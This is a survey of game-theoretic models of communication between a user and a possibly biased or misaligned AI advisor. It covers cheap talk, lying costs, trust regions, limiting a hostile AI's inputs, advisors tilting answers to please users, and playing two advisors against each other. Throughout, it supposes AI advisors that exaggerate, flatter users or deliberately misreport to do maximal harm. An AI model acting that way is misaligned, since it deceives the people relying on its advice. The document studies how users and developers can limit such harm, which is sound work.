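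Limited authority of this kind can also beat full delegation. With a bias of $25,000, plain talk conveys nothing. If the user limits the choice to $31,250 and $68,750, the advisor recommends the lower sum when the right sum is below $25,000 and the higher one otherwise. The expected loss is 0.048, compared with 0.0625 under full delegation and 0.0833 with no advice.

### Noise, conversation and mediators

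Another approach leaves the principal free to choose any action and changes only how the two sides communicate, for example by making the channel unreliable. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) trace this idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The advisor sends the pigeon in only one of two possible states of the world. If no pigeon arrives, the principal cannot tell whether the advisor sent none or the bird got lost, and this doubt makes communication possible where reliable messages would fail.

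In their own model, a random message occasionally replaces the advisor's, and the principal cannot see when this happens. When b = 0.10 and there is no noise, the advisor can report only whether θ is above 0.30, and the loss is 0.0308. If 1 message in 126 is replaced, the advisor can report which of three intervals contains θ, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32. If θ is in either of the upper two intervals, the advisor sends a message reserved for that interval. If θ is in the lowest, the advisor picks at random from all the remaining messages, so a random replacement almost certainly looks like a report of the lowest interval.

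One in six of the messages that seem to come from the lowest cell is an error. The principal therefore responds to all these messages with 0.10, although the average state in that cell is only 0.02. An advisor who sees θ = 0 wants exactly 0.10, so it is willing to report that the state is low. Without the errors, the principal would respond with 0.02, and an advisor who sees a state near the top of the cell would claim that it is in the next one.

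The finer reports alone would reduce the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0280. Losing some messages to errors raises it to 0.0285, and the principal's inability to tell which messages are errors raises it to 0.0300, which is still lower than with a perfect channel. Blume and colleagues show that a little noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2. When the bias b is between 1/4 and 1/2, plain talk conveys nothing, but any amount of noise makes some communication possible.

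In 2004, Krishna and Morgan obtained the same loss of 0.0300 without a faulty channel, by letting the two sides talk in two rounds. With a bias of $10,000, the advisor first says whether the right sum is above $20,000. If it is not, the user invests $10,000. If it is, a lottery ends the conversation with probability 4/9, and the user then invests $60,000. Otherwise the advisor says whether the right sum is above $40,000, and the user invests $70,000 if it is and $30,000 if it is not.

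An advisor that sees that the right sum is exactly $20,000 would like the user to invest $30,000. If it claims that the right sum is higher than $20,000, there is a 5/9 chance that the user invests $30,000 and a 4/9 chance that the user invests $60,000. Because of this risk, the advisor finds the claim no more attractive than admitting that the sum is no higher, which leads the user to invest $10,000. The advisor and the user can run the lottery themselves, for example by each naming a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment and using the remainder when the total is divided by 9, so that neither can influence the odds. This method depends on the advisor's dislike of risk, whereas noise can help even when losses rise only in proportion to the error.

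A neutral mediator can reproduce either method by hearing the advisor's report and making a recommendation that the principal is free to reject. The mediator has to add some randomness, because only relaying or summarizing the report would achieve nothing that the advisor couldn't achieve alone.

Goltsman and colleagues worked out how much any such scheme can achieve. Their proof implies that in every equilibrium of talk, with or without a mediator,

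principal's loss = (b(1 − b) + ℓ₀)/3

where ℓ₀ is the advisor's expected loss in the lowest state. Two requirements lead to this formula. The advisor must have no reason to misreport, and this links its loss in each state to ℓ₀ and to the average actions in all lower states. The principal must be willing to follow each recommendation, so every action has to equal the average of the states that lead to it. Combining the two requirements eliminates the actions and leaves only ℓ₀. Since ℓ₀ cannot be negative, the principal's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3, and a mediator can achieve this minimum at every bias up to 1/2.

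| Expected loss to the principal | b = 0.01 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain talk | 0.0033 | 0.0159 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Best possible mediator | 0.0033 | 0.0158 | 0.0300 | 0.0625 |
| Delegation | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0625 |
| Delegation with a cap at 1 − b | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0087 | 0.0417 |

Mediation helps very little when the bias is small. Under plain talk, ℓ₀ is at most b² for biases below 1/4, so the best mediator can remove at most a fraction b of the loss. At b = 0.01 it removes about 0.02 percent. Longer conversations do no better, because they cannot achieve anything a mediator could not. Two rounds can match the best mediator when b is at most 1/8, but no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match it when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. If a slightly biased assistant behaves as the model assumes, a user who questions it at length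 therefore gains almost nothing over a single report.

### A cost of lying

Plain talk assumes that lying does not itself make the advisor worse off. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* drops that assumption. In its main example, an advisor who claims m when the state is θ has its payoff reduced by k(m − θ)², where k measures how much it dislikes lying. With k = 1, misstating the right sum by $1,000 is as bad for the advisor as an investment $1,000 away from its ideal.

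Without a lying cost, a user who subtracted $5,000 from every figure only drove the advisor to add more. A lying cost stops this escalation because each further dollar of exaggeration raises that cost by more than the last. Over most of the range, the exaggeration settles close to b/k, where one more dollar would raise the lying cost by as much as the advisor would gain from it. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, the advisor adds about $5,000 to the right sum, the user subtracts it, and the advice is inflated but fully informative.

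The exception is at the top of the range, where the advisor has too little room to exaggerate because it cannot claim more than $100,000. It therefore makes the same claim for all the highest sums. In this example, the user learns every right sum below about $93,000 exactly but cannot tell higher sums apart. The typical error is about $520, compared with $5,000 under delegation. Even with k = 1/4, the user learns every sum below about $80,000. In this equilibrium, the loss shrinks with the cube of the bias, and the paper shows that communication beats delegation for any k of at least 1/4 and any bias below 3/16.

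The advisor accepts the penalty for these lies even though they deceive nobody, because if it told the plain truth, the user would still subtract $5,000 and invest too little. Credulous users can have a similar effect to a penalty for lying. They act on the inflated figure, so a large exaggeration would make them invest more than the advisor wants.

These results suggest that training a model to be honest may be worthwhile even if the bias remains and the honesty is imperfect. But the aversion to lying has to be strong enough. As k approaches zero, the informative range disappears and the advisor pools states into cells much as it does under cheap talk, while making extremely inflated claims. The user also has to know how much to discount the advisor's figures, because someone who takes them at face value will invest too much.

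A model trained never to make false statements might become vague instead. The paper considers this possibility for an advisor that always wants to make the state look as high as possible. If the advisor can make vague but true statements without penalty, the user can assume the lowest state that each statement allows, so the advisor gains nothing by being vague.

Kartik's penalty depends on the distance between the claim and the truth. In Bertomeu's *Private Languages* (2026), the advisor is instead penalized for departing from a private reference point, such as the output of its own valuation model. This may be closer to honesty in a language model, since training can at best teach a model to report what it believes. Bertomeu finds that even a small penalty can bring communication close to full revelation, but the reports become more and more inflated, and the advisor may end up worse off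 than if it had conveyed nothing. When the two sides' interests are close enough, all parties prefer cheap talk alone to cheap talk combined with figures tied to the reference point, because talk is already precise and the reference point adds noise.

### Choices too complex to second-guess

In the investment example, a user who learned which sum the advisor liked best could subtract $5,000 to find its own best sum. Many decisions do not allow this. For example, a patient who knows which treatment the doctor prefers cannot work out from that which treatment would be best for the patient. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) shows that in such cases talk can be perfectly efficient, and the outcome is exactly what the advisor would choose if it had full authority.

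In their model, actions lie along a line and each one leads to an outcome. The user wants an outcome of 0 and the advisor wants b. The outcomes follow a random path (a Brownian motion) that drifts downwards by an average of |μ| per unit of action, with a variance of σ² per unit. Doing nothing leads to a known outcome above b. The advisor sees the whole path, while the user knows only the starting point, the drift and the variance.

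Suppose the advisor recommends the first action along the line whose outcome is b. The user knows that the advisor prefers this outcome and would like to move a little further down the path. A small further step improves the user's expected squared error by 2b|μ| per unit, but it also adds σ² of variance per unit. The user therefore follows the recommendation if

b ≤ σ²/(2|μ|)

The ratio σ²/|μ| measures how complex the choice is. When it is large, the user knows too little about what nearby actions would do to risk changing the recommendation. Aybas and Callander show that the advisor can do still better when its choice of recommendation makes the alternatives look worse, and the result then holds for large biases as well as small ones.

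The user's loss is b², the same as under delegation. The user keeps the right to decide, but that right is worth nothing here because the advisor gets its preferred outcome every time. If the user becomes better at predicting the effects of small changes, this equilibrium can stop holding, and some of the advisor's information goes unused again. Deimen and Szalay reach a similar conclusion in a model where what the advisor learns is not fixed in advance. The advisor honestly reports its inferences but not the observations behind them, the decision-maker accepts the advice as stated, and the outcome is the same as under delegation.

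### Commitment to rewards or to a reporting rule

If the principal can reward the advisor, it can cancel the bias directly. In the quadratic examples of Bergemann and colleagues, the principal can commit to a reward that depends on the action. Suppose it charges the advisor 2b for each unit of a. The advisor's payoff becomes

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba

which is highest at a = θ. The advisor now wants what the principal wants in every state. It can take the decision itself or report the state truthfully, and either way the principal loses nothing. The principal does not need to observe θ, even afterwards, because the same charge works in every state. When the advisor is an AI system, the reward need not cost any money.

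However, the charge has to match the bias. If the bias varies and the principal sets the charge for its average, the average error disappears but the variance remains. The principal also has to measure the action accurately and needs a reward that influences the advisor's behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues show that the principal can achieve less as measurement gets worse. A principal who can measure the state but not the action can still get the advisor to reveal what it believes about the state, though not what it wants. If the principal can measure neither, rewards achieve nothing. These conditions are demanding for AI systems, because a developer who knew the bias and could adjust the rewards this precisely might have trained the system without the bias.

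The advisor can also make the commitment. Goltsman and colleagues note that in the standard game, an advisor able to bind itself to any reporting rule would choose to tell the whole truth. Vagueness harms the advisor as much as it harms the principal. A developer who could credibly bind an advisor to a reporting rule would therefore want the rule to be fully truthful, even if the developer shared the advisor's bias.

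This depends on the advisor wanting a higher action when the state is higher. Commitment helps the user much less when the advisor wants the same answer whatever the facts are. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who has to guess the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI system knows the answers and wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. It commits to the reporting rule that best serves this aim, and the user knows the rule.

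They prove that the advice can eliminate at most half of the errors the user would expect to make without it. The user's expected number of correct guesses therefore rises by at most 50 percent. The proof uses a rule the system can always choose. Under this rule, the system draws a second, random set of answers and shows the user both sets without saying which is real. Where the two sets disagree, the user considers "yes" and "no" equally likely and may as well guess "yes". This guarantees the system a certain number of "yes" guesses. Any rule it prefers must produce at least as many, which limits how accurate the user's guesses can be.

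The user's gain also depends on how the questions are related. In an example with six related questions, the user's expected score rises by about 26 percent. If the answers are independent, the user gains nothing. In the simplest case, the advisor recommends every good project and half of the bad ones. A user who follows these recommendations is right two times in three, which is as often as a user who rejects every project without listening.

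## Advisors whose bias is unknown or shaped by the user

The standard game assumes that the user knows the advisor's bias, but users of AI systems rarely do. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) argue that users of an opaque system may be unable to tell whether a recommendation is noisy, systematically biased or actively harmful. If so, it is wrong to model a misaligned AI system as an advisor with a known, constant bias.

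Economists have tried several alternatives to assuming that the advisor's bias is known and fixed. In some models, the user knows only how likely each bias is. In others, the user assumes that a misaligned advisor may say anything. In the most recent models, the distortion depends on what the user wants or believes. The choice of model affects which reports a user can believe.

### Knowing only the odds

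A stock analyst may want investors to do well or may want to promote a share, and investors often cannot tell which. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that any such uncertainty makes it impossible for the analyst to reveal everything they know. Coarse ratings like those brokerages use arise in equilibrium. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose aims match the investor's can credibly convey bad news but never good news.

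In the investment example, suppose nine advisors in ten share the user's aims, while the tenth wants as much invested as possible whatever the accounts show. Low recommendations are believable because the tenth advisor would never make one. High recommendations could come from either kind, so the user responds to all of them by investing the same sum, which in equilibrium is $76,000. This is the weighted average of two possibilities. After a high recommendation, there is a 68 percent chance that the advisor is aligned, in which case the right sum averages $88,000, and a 32 percent chance that it is biased, in which case the right sum averages $50,000. An aligned advisor will therefore be believed when it truthfully recommends $40,000, but it cannot get the user to invest more than $76,000 even when the right sum is $90,000.

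If q is the chance of a biased advisor, the highest sum the user will invest, as a share of the total, is 1/(1 + √q). The expected loss is

q / (3(1 + √q)²)

For small q this is close to q/3. With a 1 percent chance that the advisor wants everything invested, the user loses 0.0028, slightly less than the 0.0033 lost when the advisor is certain to have a bias of $1,000.

Market data show a similar asymmetry. *Credibility and cheap talk of securities analysts* used a large database of earnings forecasts and found that investors react more to bad news than to good news. The difference is larger when investors have more reason to suspect the analyst of bias.

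### When disclosing the bias makes advice worse

In the example above, telling users what kind of advisor they have would reduce the expected loss from 0.0192 to 0.0083. Users with an aligned advisor would learn everything, and users with a biased one would ignore it.

Disclosure has the opposite effect when advisors may be biased in either direction. Suppose the advisor is equally likely to lean $5,000 upwards or downwards. A recommendation of $45,000 is then equally likely to come from an upward-biased advisor that sees $40,000 is best and from a downward-biased one that sees $50,000 is best. The average is $45,000, so the user does best to follow the recommendation exactly, except near the ends of the range, where the user invests no less than $5,000 and no more than $95,000. Neither kind of advisor has a reason to exaggerate, since each gets the sum it wants. The expected loss is 0.0023,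 the same as under delegation with a cap. If a regulator forced the advisor to reveal the direction of its bias, the user would start correcting for it, the advisor would indicate only which of three ranges contains the best sum, and the loss would rise to 0.0159. With a bias of $30,000 either way, disclosure would end communication.

Li, in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, found that disclosing the advisor's bias never benefits either side when its direction is uncertain, and that the user does better when the two directions are closer to equally likely. In a more general comparison, Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that both parties do better without disclosure in many scenarios. Hiding the bias lets the more biased kind of advisor communicate more precisely. According to Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, the user may prefer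 not to know the bias if large errors hurt the user disproportionately enough.

Disclosing an advisor's bias can also hurt the decision maker when the advisor can prove what it says. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may have learned nothing, in which case it stays silent. A decision maker who knows that the expert is biased upwards suspects that a silent expert is hiding a low state, and so chooses a low action. This is a worse decision if the expert really had nothing to report. The paper finds that mandatory disclosure hurts the decision maker when the expert's bias is small.

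A user also can't rely on a single advisor to admit its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues let an advisor announce whether its bias is high or low before it learns the state. If both announcements led to equally detailed conversations, a highly biased advisor would claim to have a low bias so that the user would discount its recommendations less. If the user rewarded advisors for admitting a high bias by having a more detailed conversation with them, advisors with a low bias would start claiming a high one before the reward was large enough to keep highly biased advisors honest. Honest announcements become possible when two advisors compete for the job. But Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, showed that a decision maker who is worried enough about extremely biased experts may do better to consult one expert than two.

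All these comparisons hold the advisor's bias fixed, so they leave out two possible benefits of disclosure. Users might switch to a better advisor, or the developer might be embarrassed into reducing the bias.

### Good advisors who fear looking biased

A user's doubt about an advisor can also distort its advice even when the advisor is unbiased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an advisor that the decision maker consults twice. In the investment example, suppose the advisor has a signal about whether a business will succeed, and the signal is right three times in four. The advisor is equally likely to be good, meaning that it shares the user's aims, or bad, meaning that it always wants more invested. The user invests a share equal to the estimated probability of success, later sees whether the business succeeded, revises their opinion of the advisor and asks about another business.

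In the second round, the advisor no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so a good advisor tells the truth and a bad one always gives a favourable report. A user who was sure that the advisor was good would invest 75 percent after a favourable report, but a user who thinks good and bad are equally likely invests only 58 percent. A good advisor therefore wants to enter the second round with a good reputation so that the user will act on its advice.

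Suppose that in the first round, too, good advisors tell the truth and bad ones always report favourably. After a favourable report, the user's confidence that the advisor is good falls from 50 percent to 43 percent if the business succeeds and to 20 percent if it fails. An unfavourable report raises that confidence to 100 percent, even if the business then succeeds. A favourable report lowers confidence even when it proves right, because bad advisors give favourable reports more often than good ones do.

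A good advisor with a favourable signal is therefore tempted to report an unfavourable one to look unbiased. Morris proved that if the second decision matters enough compared with the first, the first conversation conveys nothing, including whether the advisor is biased. As good advisors give false unfavourable reports more often, the user relies less on such reports, so another false one does less harm to the current decision.

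Reputation also has benefits, since a bad advisor may sometimes tell the truth to protect its standing, and the user may learn which kind of advisor it has. Whether these benefits outweigh the harms depends on the parameters. In a related recommendation game with three states, Ballyk shows that an aligned advisor under suspicion does best by making the most useful recommendation that the listener would follow.

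If developers retrain or withdraw any AI system that appears to have a particular fault, such as pushing purchases, they could create the incentive that Morris describes. This would require the system to care about its later influence, which is a substantial assumption. Morris's result also requires the advisor's signal to be noisy and unverifiable. If the advisor could prove afterwards what it had seen, concern for its reputation could keep it honest, so reliable records of a system's inputs might remove the problem. A good advisor that values truthfulness for its own sake would also be easier to distinguish from a bad one.

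### Trusting moderate reports and capping extreme ones

Dworczak and Smolin drop the assumption that the user knows what a misaligned advisor wants. With probability α the advisor reports its belief about the state truthfully; otherwise it is misaligned and can send any message. The user knows α and how likely the advisor is to hold each belief, and may have some private information. The user looks for the decision rule that gives the best expected result if a misaligned advisor does as much harm as it can. They do not claim that misaligned systems are hostile, but adopt this criterion because users cannot rule out any particular output from such a system.

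They prove that the best rule always amounts to a trust region, a connected set of reports that the user takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the user acts as though the advisor had reported the belief on the region's edge that would serve the user best if the report were true. A user who reacted strongly to extreme reports would let a misaligned advisor cause large losses.

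Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs further tests. The doctor has examined the patient, and an AI system has read a scan and reports the probability that the patient is sick. Beforehand, the patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be the AI's true estimate. The doctor's examination is just as informative as the scan, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. The lower edge of the trust region is then

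(√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)) / (2α)

for α above one half, and the upper edge is 1 minus this figure. The accuracy figures below follow from the same assumptions. They give the share of correct decisions that the doctor can count on if a misaligned system does its worst.

| Chance that the AI is truthful | Reports taken at face value | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent or less | none | 75.0 percent |
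| 75 percent | 36 to 64 percent | 76.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 24 to 76 percent | 79.7 percent |
| 99 percent | 8 to 92 percent | 82.8 percent |
| 100 percent | all | 83.3 percent |

At α = 0.75, the doctor treats a reported 95 percent chance of sickness as 64 percent. In 27 percent of all cases, the system is truthful and reports a chance above 64 percent, and its average estimate is then 82 percent. In another 12.5 percent, the system is misaligned and makes such a report although its true estimate is below one half, with an average of 25 percent. The weighted average of the two is 64 percent, so the cap matches the estimate Bayes' rule gives against the most damaging strategy, and the doctor does not have to commit to the cap in advance. If the doctor believed every report, the guaranteed accuracy would be 69 percent, which is worse than ignoring the AI.

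In a partition equilibrium, where the advisor's bias is small and known, every report conveys only a range, even in the middle of the scale. When the bias is unknown, moderate reports are conveyed exactly, because a misaligned advisor gains nothing by sending them, but the doctor ignores the difference between strong and very strong evidence. A near-certain report never settles the matter without support from the doctor's own findings. The range of reports conveyed exactly also shifts with the stakes. If missing a sick patient is the worse mistake, the doctor already leans towards testing when sickness seems likely, so she reacts less to further evidence there and can trust high reports more than low ones.

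With two states, advice is worthless unless the chance that the advisor is truthful exceeds one half. At exactly one half, a misaligned advisor can make every message equally likely in both states by always reporting the opposite of the truth. Below one half, it can do the same by lying less often.

The threshold can be much lower when there are more states. Suppose one of ten treatments is right for a patient, each is equally likely to be right, and the advisor knows which it is but is truthful only 20 percent of the time. A misaligned advisor can name any of the nine wrong treatments, but the named treatment is still right at least 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a random choice. Dworczak and Smolin show that with N states, the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on the advisor's information.

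These low thresholds hold only if the user has enough different actions to choose from. If there are only two actions and the user has no private information, the best rule is almost always to trust everything or nothing, and the threshold is at least one half. For example, if a project has a one-third chance of being good, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the user should follow the advisor only if it is truthful more than two thirds of the time. Below that level, the expected loss from a misaligned advisor that recommends bad projects exceeds the expected gain from a truthful one.

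It makes no difference in this model whether the good advisor is truthful by habit or chooses its messages to help the user. It can matter in other cheap-talk games, and *Honesty vs. advocacy* finds that neither kind of advisor is always better for the user.

A stronger objection is that planning for the worst case discards information. A user who suspects a shopping assistant of wanting larger purchases has no reason to doubt it when it advises against one, but the trust region caps low reports as well as high ones. The user also has to choose a value for α, and it is unclear how.

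### Limiting what a possibly hostile AI is told

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) also assumes that the AI either helps the user or does as much harm as it can, but here the user controls what the AI receives instead of capping what it reports. For example, a hospital knows what share of patients needs a treatment. It gives the AI an additional patient attribute and asks how that attribute relates to need. The hospital gains 1 for treating a patient who needs the treatment and loses 1 for treating one who does not. A hostile AI can lie about the relationship, but its report must agree with the overall share the hospital already knows.

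Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment, and the attribute separates 10 percent of patients from the rest. The AI can get the hospital to treat those 10 percent. In the best case all of them need treatment, and in the worst case none do. The AI cannot get the other 90 percent treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 30 percent of all patients do. The size of the smaller group limits both the possible gain and harm.

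The AI has more room to lie when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to one half. If 40 percent need treatment and the attribute splits patients 40 to 60, an honest AI may be able to identify exactly the right patients, for a gain of 0.4. A hostile AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment when none do, for a loss of 0.6. A hospital that weighs the best and worst cases by their probabilities should reveal this attribute only if the chance that the AI is hostile is below one third. If the chance is between one third and one half, the hospital should choose an attribute that isolates about 20 percent of patients, and if it is above one half, the hospital should reveal nothing.

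The user again stops listening at one half, but these payoffs are more extreme than Dworczak and Smolin's. In the best case, the attribute is as informative as it could be, and in the worst case, a hostile AI has the most damaging possible facts to misreport. In *Robust Trust*, the user knows how informative the advisor's evidence is and is uncertain only about how a misaligned advisor will report it.

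### Advisors that want to please

A language model may also distort its advice depending on who is asking. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. The AI has better information than the user about an important fact, and it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

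Sophisticated users expect the AI's bias and subtract it, but they still learn less because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. As a simplified example, suppose an advisor changes its figure by only $500 for every $1,000 change in the right sum. A user who could read the figure perfectly would recover the right sum by doubling every difference, and would lose nothing. But if the advisor's wording is so loose that the user can read the figure only to within about $5,000, doubling the differences also doubles that error, to about $10,000.

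Users who underestimate how much the AI tilts its answers to please them mistake that tilt for information. Their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs, which produces polarization and radicalization. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed users receive more informative and less tilted advice. Teaching users to see through the tilt has mixed effects, because it can help them interpret the AI's messages but also make those messages worse. The distortion does the most damage when a user's preferences and prior beliefs diverge, contrary to the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which they coincide.

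An advisor with no wish to please and no other bias can still fall short if it has to guess what the user wants. Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, study an AI that knows the right investment for someone who wants shares and the right one for someone who wants bonds. The user thinks that shares are the right target with probability p, while the AI puts that probability at p̂. The AI averages the two investments, using p̂ as the weight on shares, and recommends the result. A user with a different p would like to reweight the two figures but sees only their average. The resulting loss is

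(p − p̂)² / (p̂² + (1 − p̂)²)

where each of the two right investments has a variance of 1. The loss is zero when the AI has guessed correctly. If p is 0.7 and the AI guesses 0.5, the loss is 0.08, but if it guesses 0.9, the loss is only 0.05. The guesses are equally wrong, but the more opinionated one gives a recommendation that mostly reflects a single figure, which is easier to interpret. An AI that reported both figures separately would avoid the loss altogether.

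Huang and Ouyang also simulated such conversations with GPT-5 in both roles. They used 500 investor profiles from a 2022 survey and measured accuracy against an investment questionnaire. The simulated investors' accuracy rose from 71.3 to 85.4 percent while they answered the advisor's questions, and only to 87.0 percent after they saw its recommendation, so most of the benefit came from working out their own preferences. Accuracy was 83.5 percent when the advisor remembered only the last exchange and 88.3 percent when it remembered the whole conversation. Simulated investors may be better than real people at putting their preferences into words, so these figures are weak evidence of how much human users would gain.

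### What a small departure from alignment costs

"Slightly misaligned" can mean a small b, a small chance of a bad advisor or a small wish to please. The table gives the expected loss in the investment example for departures of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The last row applies Dworczak and Smolin's rule, whose trust regions are the same here as in the doctor's case.

| What the number measures | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
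|---|---|---|---|
| Known upward bias | 0.0033 | 0.0159 | 0.0308 |
| Bias up or down, equally likely | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0087 |
| Chance that the advisor wants the maximum invested | 0.0028 | 0.0111 | 0.0192 |
| Chance that the advisor does its worst | 0.0050 | 0.0210 | 0.0364 |

For small departures, the losses are about b/3, b², q/3 and 7(1 − α)/12. These formulas show how quickly each loss shrinks, but they do not rank the dangers, because a bias is a distance and q is a probability. Halving a known bias or the chance of a bad advisor roughly halves the loss, but halving a bias of unknown direction cuts it to about a quarter. The loss from misjudging the user's preferences also falls with the square of the error. For an advisor that wishes to please, how quickly the loss shrinks depends on how its responsiveness changes with that wish. If responsiveness falls in proportion to the wish,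 a small wish to please causes a loss proportional to both the wish and the square of the reading error.

Advisors with similar average losses can pose very different risks. A known bias of $1,000 makes every answer a little vague. With a 1 percent chance of a hostile advisor, most answers are exact, but occasionally one leads to an investment that is wrong by $50,000 or more. If such errors do more harm than squared losses imply, the table understates the danger of a small 1 − α.

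The risks also call for different tests. A constant bias affects every answer, so a developer can estimate it from relatively few answers. If a system gives a hostile answer 1 percent of the time, a developer needs about 300 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the 1 percent is the chance that the whole system is hostile, more tests help only if its hostility shows during testing. Egorov and Sonin propose measuring an AI's tendency to please users by varying users' stated preferences and prior beliefs independently and comparing the answers. This can show how strongly the AI responds to the facts, even when the tester cannot change them.

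## Two advisors on a single question

A user with a single advisor has nothing to compare its report with. Suppose two AI systems have each read the business's accounts, so both know that the right sum to invest is $40,000. Both are biased, and the user hears them before deciding how much to invest. Since they read the same accounts, any difference between their reports proves that at least one is lying. If the user responds to differences in the right way, two advisors can reveal a sum that neither would reveal alone.

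The problem comes from political science. In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules with a Heterogeneous Committee* (1989), Gilligan and Krehbiel modelled a legislature that hears from two expert committee members with opposed biases. They found an equilibrium in which the legislature does not learn everything, but they did not prove that this was the best possible outcome. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that the legislature can do better. With opposed members, the legislature can achieve full efficiency if it may pass any policy, but not if it must choose between a member's proposal and the status quo. Whether the same is true for other pairs of advisors depends on the directions of their biases and on whether one advisor hears the other before speaking.

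### Two advisors who both want more

Suppose one advisor wants the user to invest $5,000 too much and the other wants $10,000 too much. The user questions them separately, so that neither sees the other's answer, and invests the lower of the two amounts they recommend.

If the second advisor truthfully reports $40,000, the first cannot gain by lying. It would like the user to invest $45,000, but if it reports $45,000, the user still invests the lower figure, $40,000. If it reports $38,000, the user invests $38,000, even further from what it wants. The second advisor is in the same position, so both may as well tell the truth, and the user learns the right sum exactly. If the user had only the less biased advisor, the typical error would be about $12,600.

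The size of the biases makes no difference. Two advisors who each wanted $60,000 too much would be just as informative under this rule, although either of them alone would convey nothing. If both advisors want too little, the user should act on the higher report. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) proves that full revelation is always possible when the biases point in the same direction, whatever the range of states.

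For this to be an equilibrium, the user has to believe the lower figure whenever the reports differ. Bayes' rule does not determine this belief, because the reports never differ in equilibrium. The belief is at least reasonable, since an advisor who wants a larger investment has no obvious motive for understating the right sum. One weakness of the rule is that it doesn't penalize exaggeration. An advisor who reports $45,000 while the other reports $40,000 is no better or worse off for it, and two advisors who agreed to exaggerate together would both gain.

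### Opposed biases

The lower-report rule fails if one advisor wants less invested, because that advisor would report a lower figure. The user then needs a different response to disagreement that deters both advisors at once, since the user cannot tell which of them lied.

Let the upward-biased advisor have bias b₁ and report r₁, and let the downward-biased advisor have a bias of size b₂ and report r₂. In a truthful equilibrium, each advisor considers lying on the assumption that the other tells the truth. There are therefore two possibilities to guard against:

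- If r₂ is the truth, the upward advisor lied. It gains from any action between r₂ and r₂ + 2b₁.
- If r₁ is the truth, the downward advisor lied. It gains from any action between r₁ − 2b₂ and r₁.

An action deters both advisors if it lies outside both ranges. When the upward advisor has given the lower figure, any action between the two reports lies outside both. Finding such an action is difficult in the more natural case, where each advisor has shaded its report in the direction it prefers.

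Suppose both biases are $5,000, the upward advisor reports $42,000 and the downward advisor reports $40,000. Investing between $40,000 and $50,000 would reward the upward advisor if it lied, and investing between $32,000 and $42,000 would reward the downward advisor if it lied, so the user has to invest at most $32,000 or at least $50,000. Say the user invests $32,000. If the right sum was $40,000, the upward advisor wanted $45,000 and ended up further from it than if it had told the truth. If the right sum was $42,000, the downward advisor wanted $37,000. It missed that by $5,000, as it would have by telling the truth, so it gained nothing by lying. Investing $41,000, halfway between the two reports, would have rewarded whichever advisor lied.

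Near the ends of the scale there may be no such action. Investing nothing (a = 0) deters both advisors unless r₁ is below 2b₂. Investing everything (a = 1) deters both unless r₂ is above 1 − 2b₁. When the upward advisor has given the higher figure, both of these responses can fail only if

1 − 2b₁ < r₂ < r₁ < 2b₂

and no reports satisfy this if b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1/2. The user can then always find a deterrent, and full revelation is an equilibrium.

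If the biases sum to more than half the length of the scale, then for some disagreements no investment deters both advisors from lying. With biases of $30,000 each way and reports of $50,000 and $45,000, the two ranges together cover the whole scale, so every possible investment would reward one advisor or the other for lying. There can't be a gap between the ranges for any pair of reports, because the reports would have to be at least 2(b₁ + b₂) apart, which is more than the length of the scale.

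The condition agrees with the published results. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, lets the state run from −W to W and proves that opposed advisors can reveal everything if and only if the sizes of their biases sum to at most W, half the width of the range. Ambrus and Takahashi extend the argument to state spaces of any shape and point out that the result does not depend on how likely each state is. If the state is unbounded, full revelation is always possible.

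Two advisors with equal and opposite biases can reveal the right sum to the dollar if each bias is below $25,000. A single advisor conveys nothing once its bias reaches $25,000, and is nearly useless when its bias is just below that.

These limits assume that the advisors do not randomize. Suppose instead that each advisor adds a random digit, 0 or 1, to its report. If their figures differ, the user invests nothing when the digits match and everything when they do not. An advisor that lies then has an equal chance of either outcome, and it does not prefer that gamble to telling the truth as long as its bias is at most $50,000.

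All these equilibria depend on the user responding to a small disagreement between the advisors by making a decision that neither report supports. Battaglini described his own construction as "just a theoretical possibility".

### When one advisor hears the other

The results change if the advisors speak in turn. Suppose the same two upward-biased advisors face the lower-report rule, but the one with the $10,000 bias hears the other's report before giving its own. The first advisor reports $45,000. The second wants the user to invest $50,000 and cannot get that, but it can repeat $45,000, which it prefers to the truth. The user sees two matching reports and invests $5,000 too much.

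Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study two perfectly informed advisors who speak publicly, one after the other. The advisors do not fully reveal what they know in any equilibrium. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if they lean in opposite directions, but never better if they lean in the same direction.

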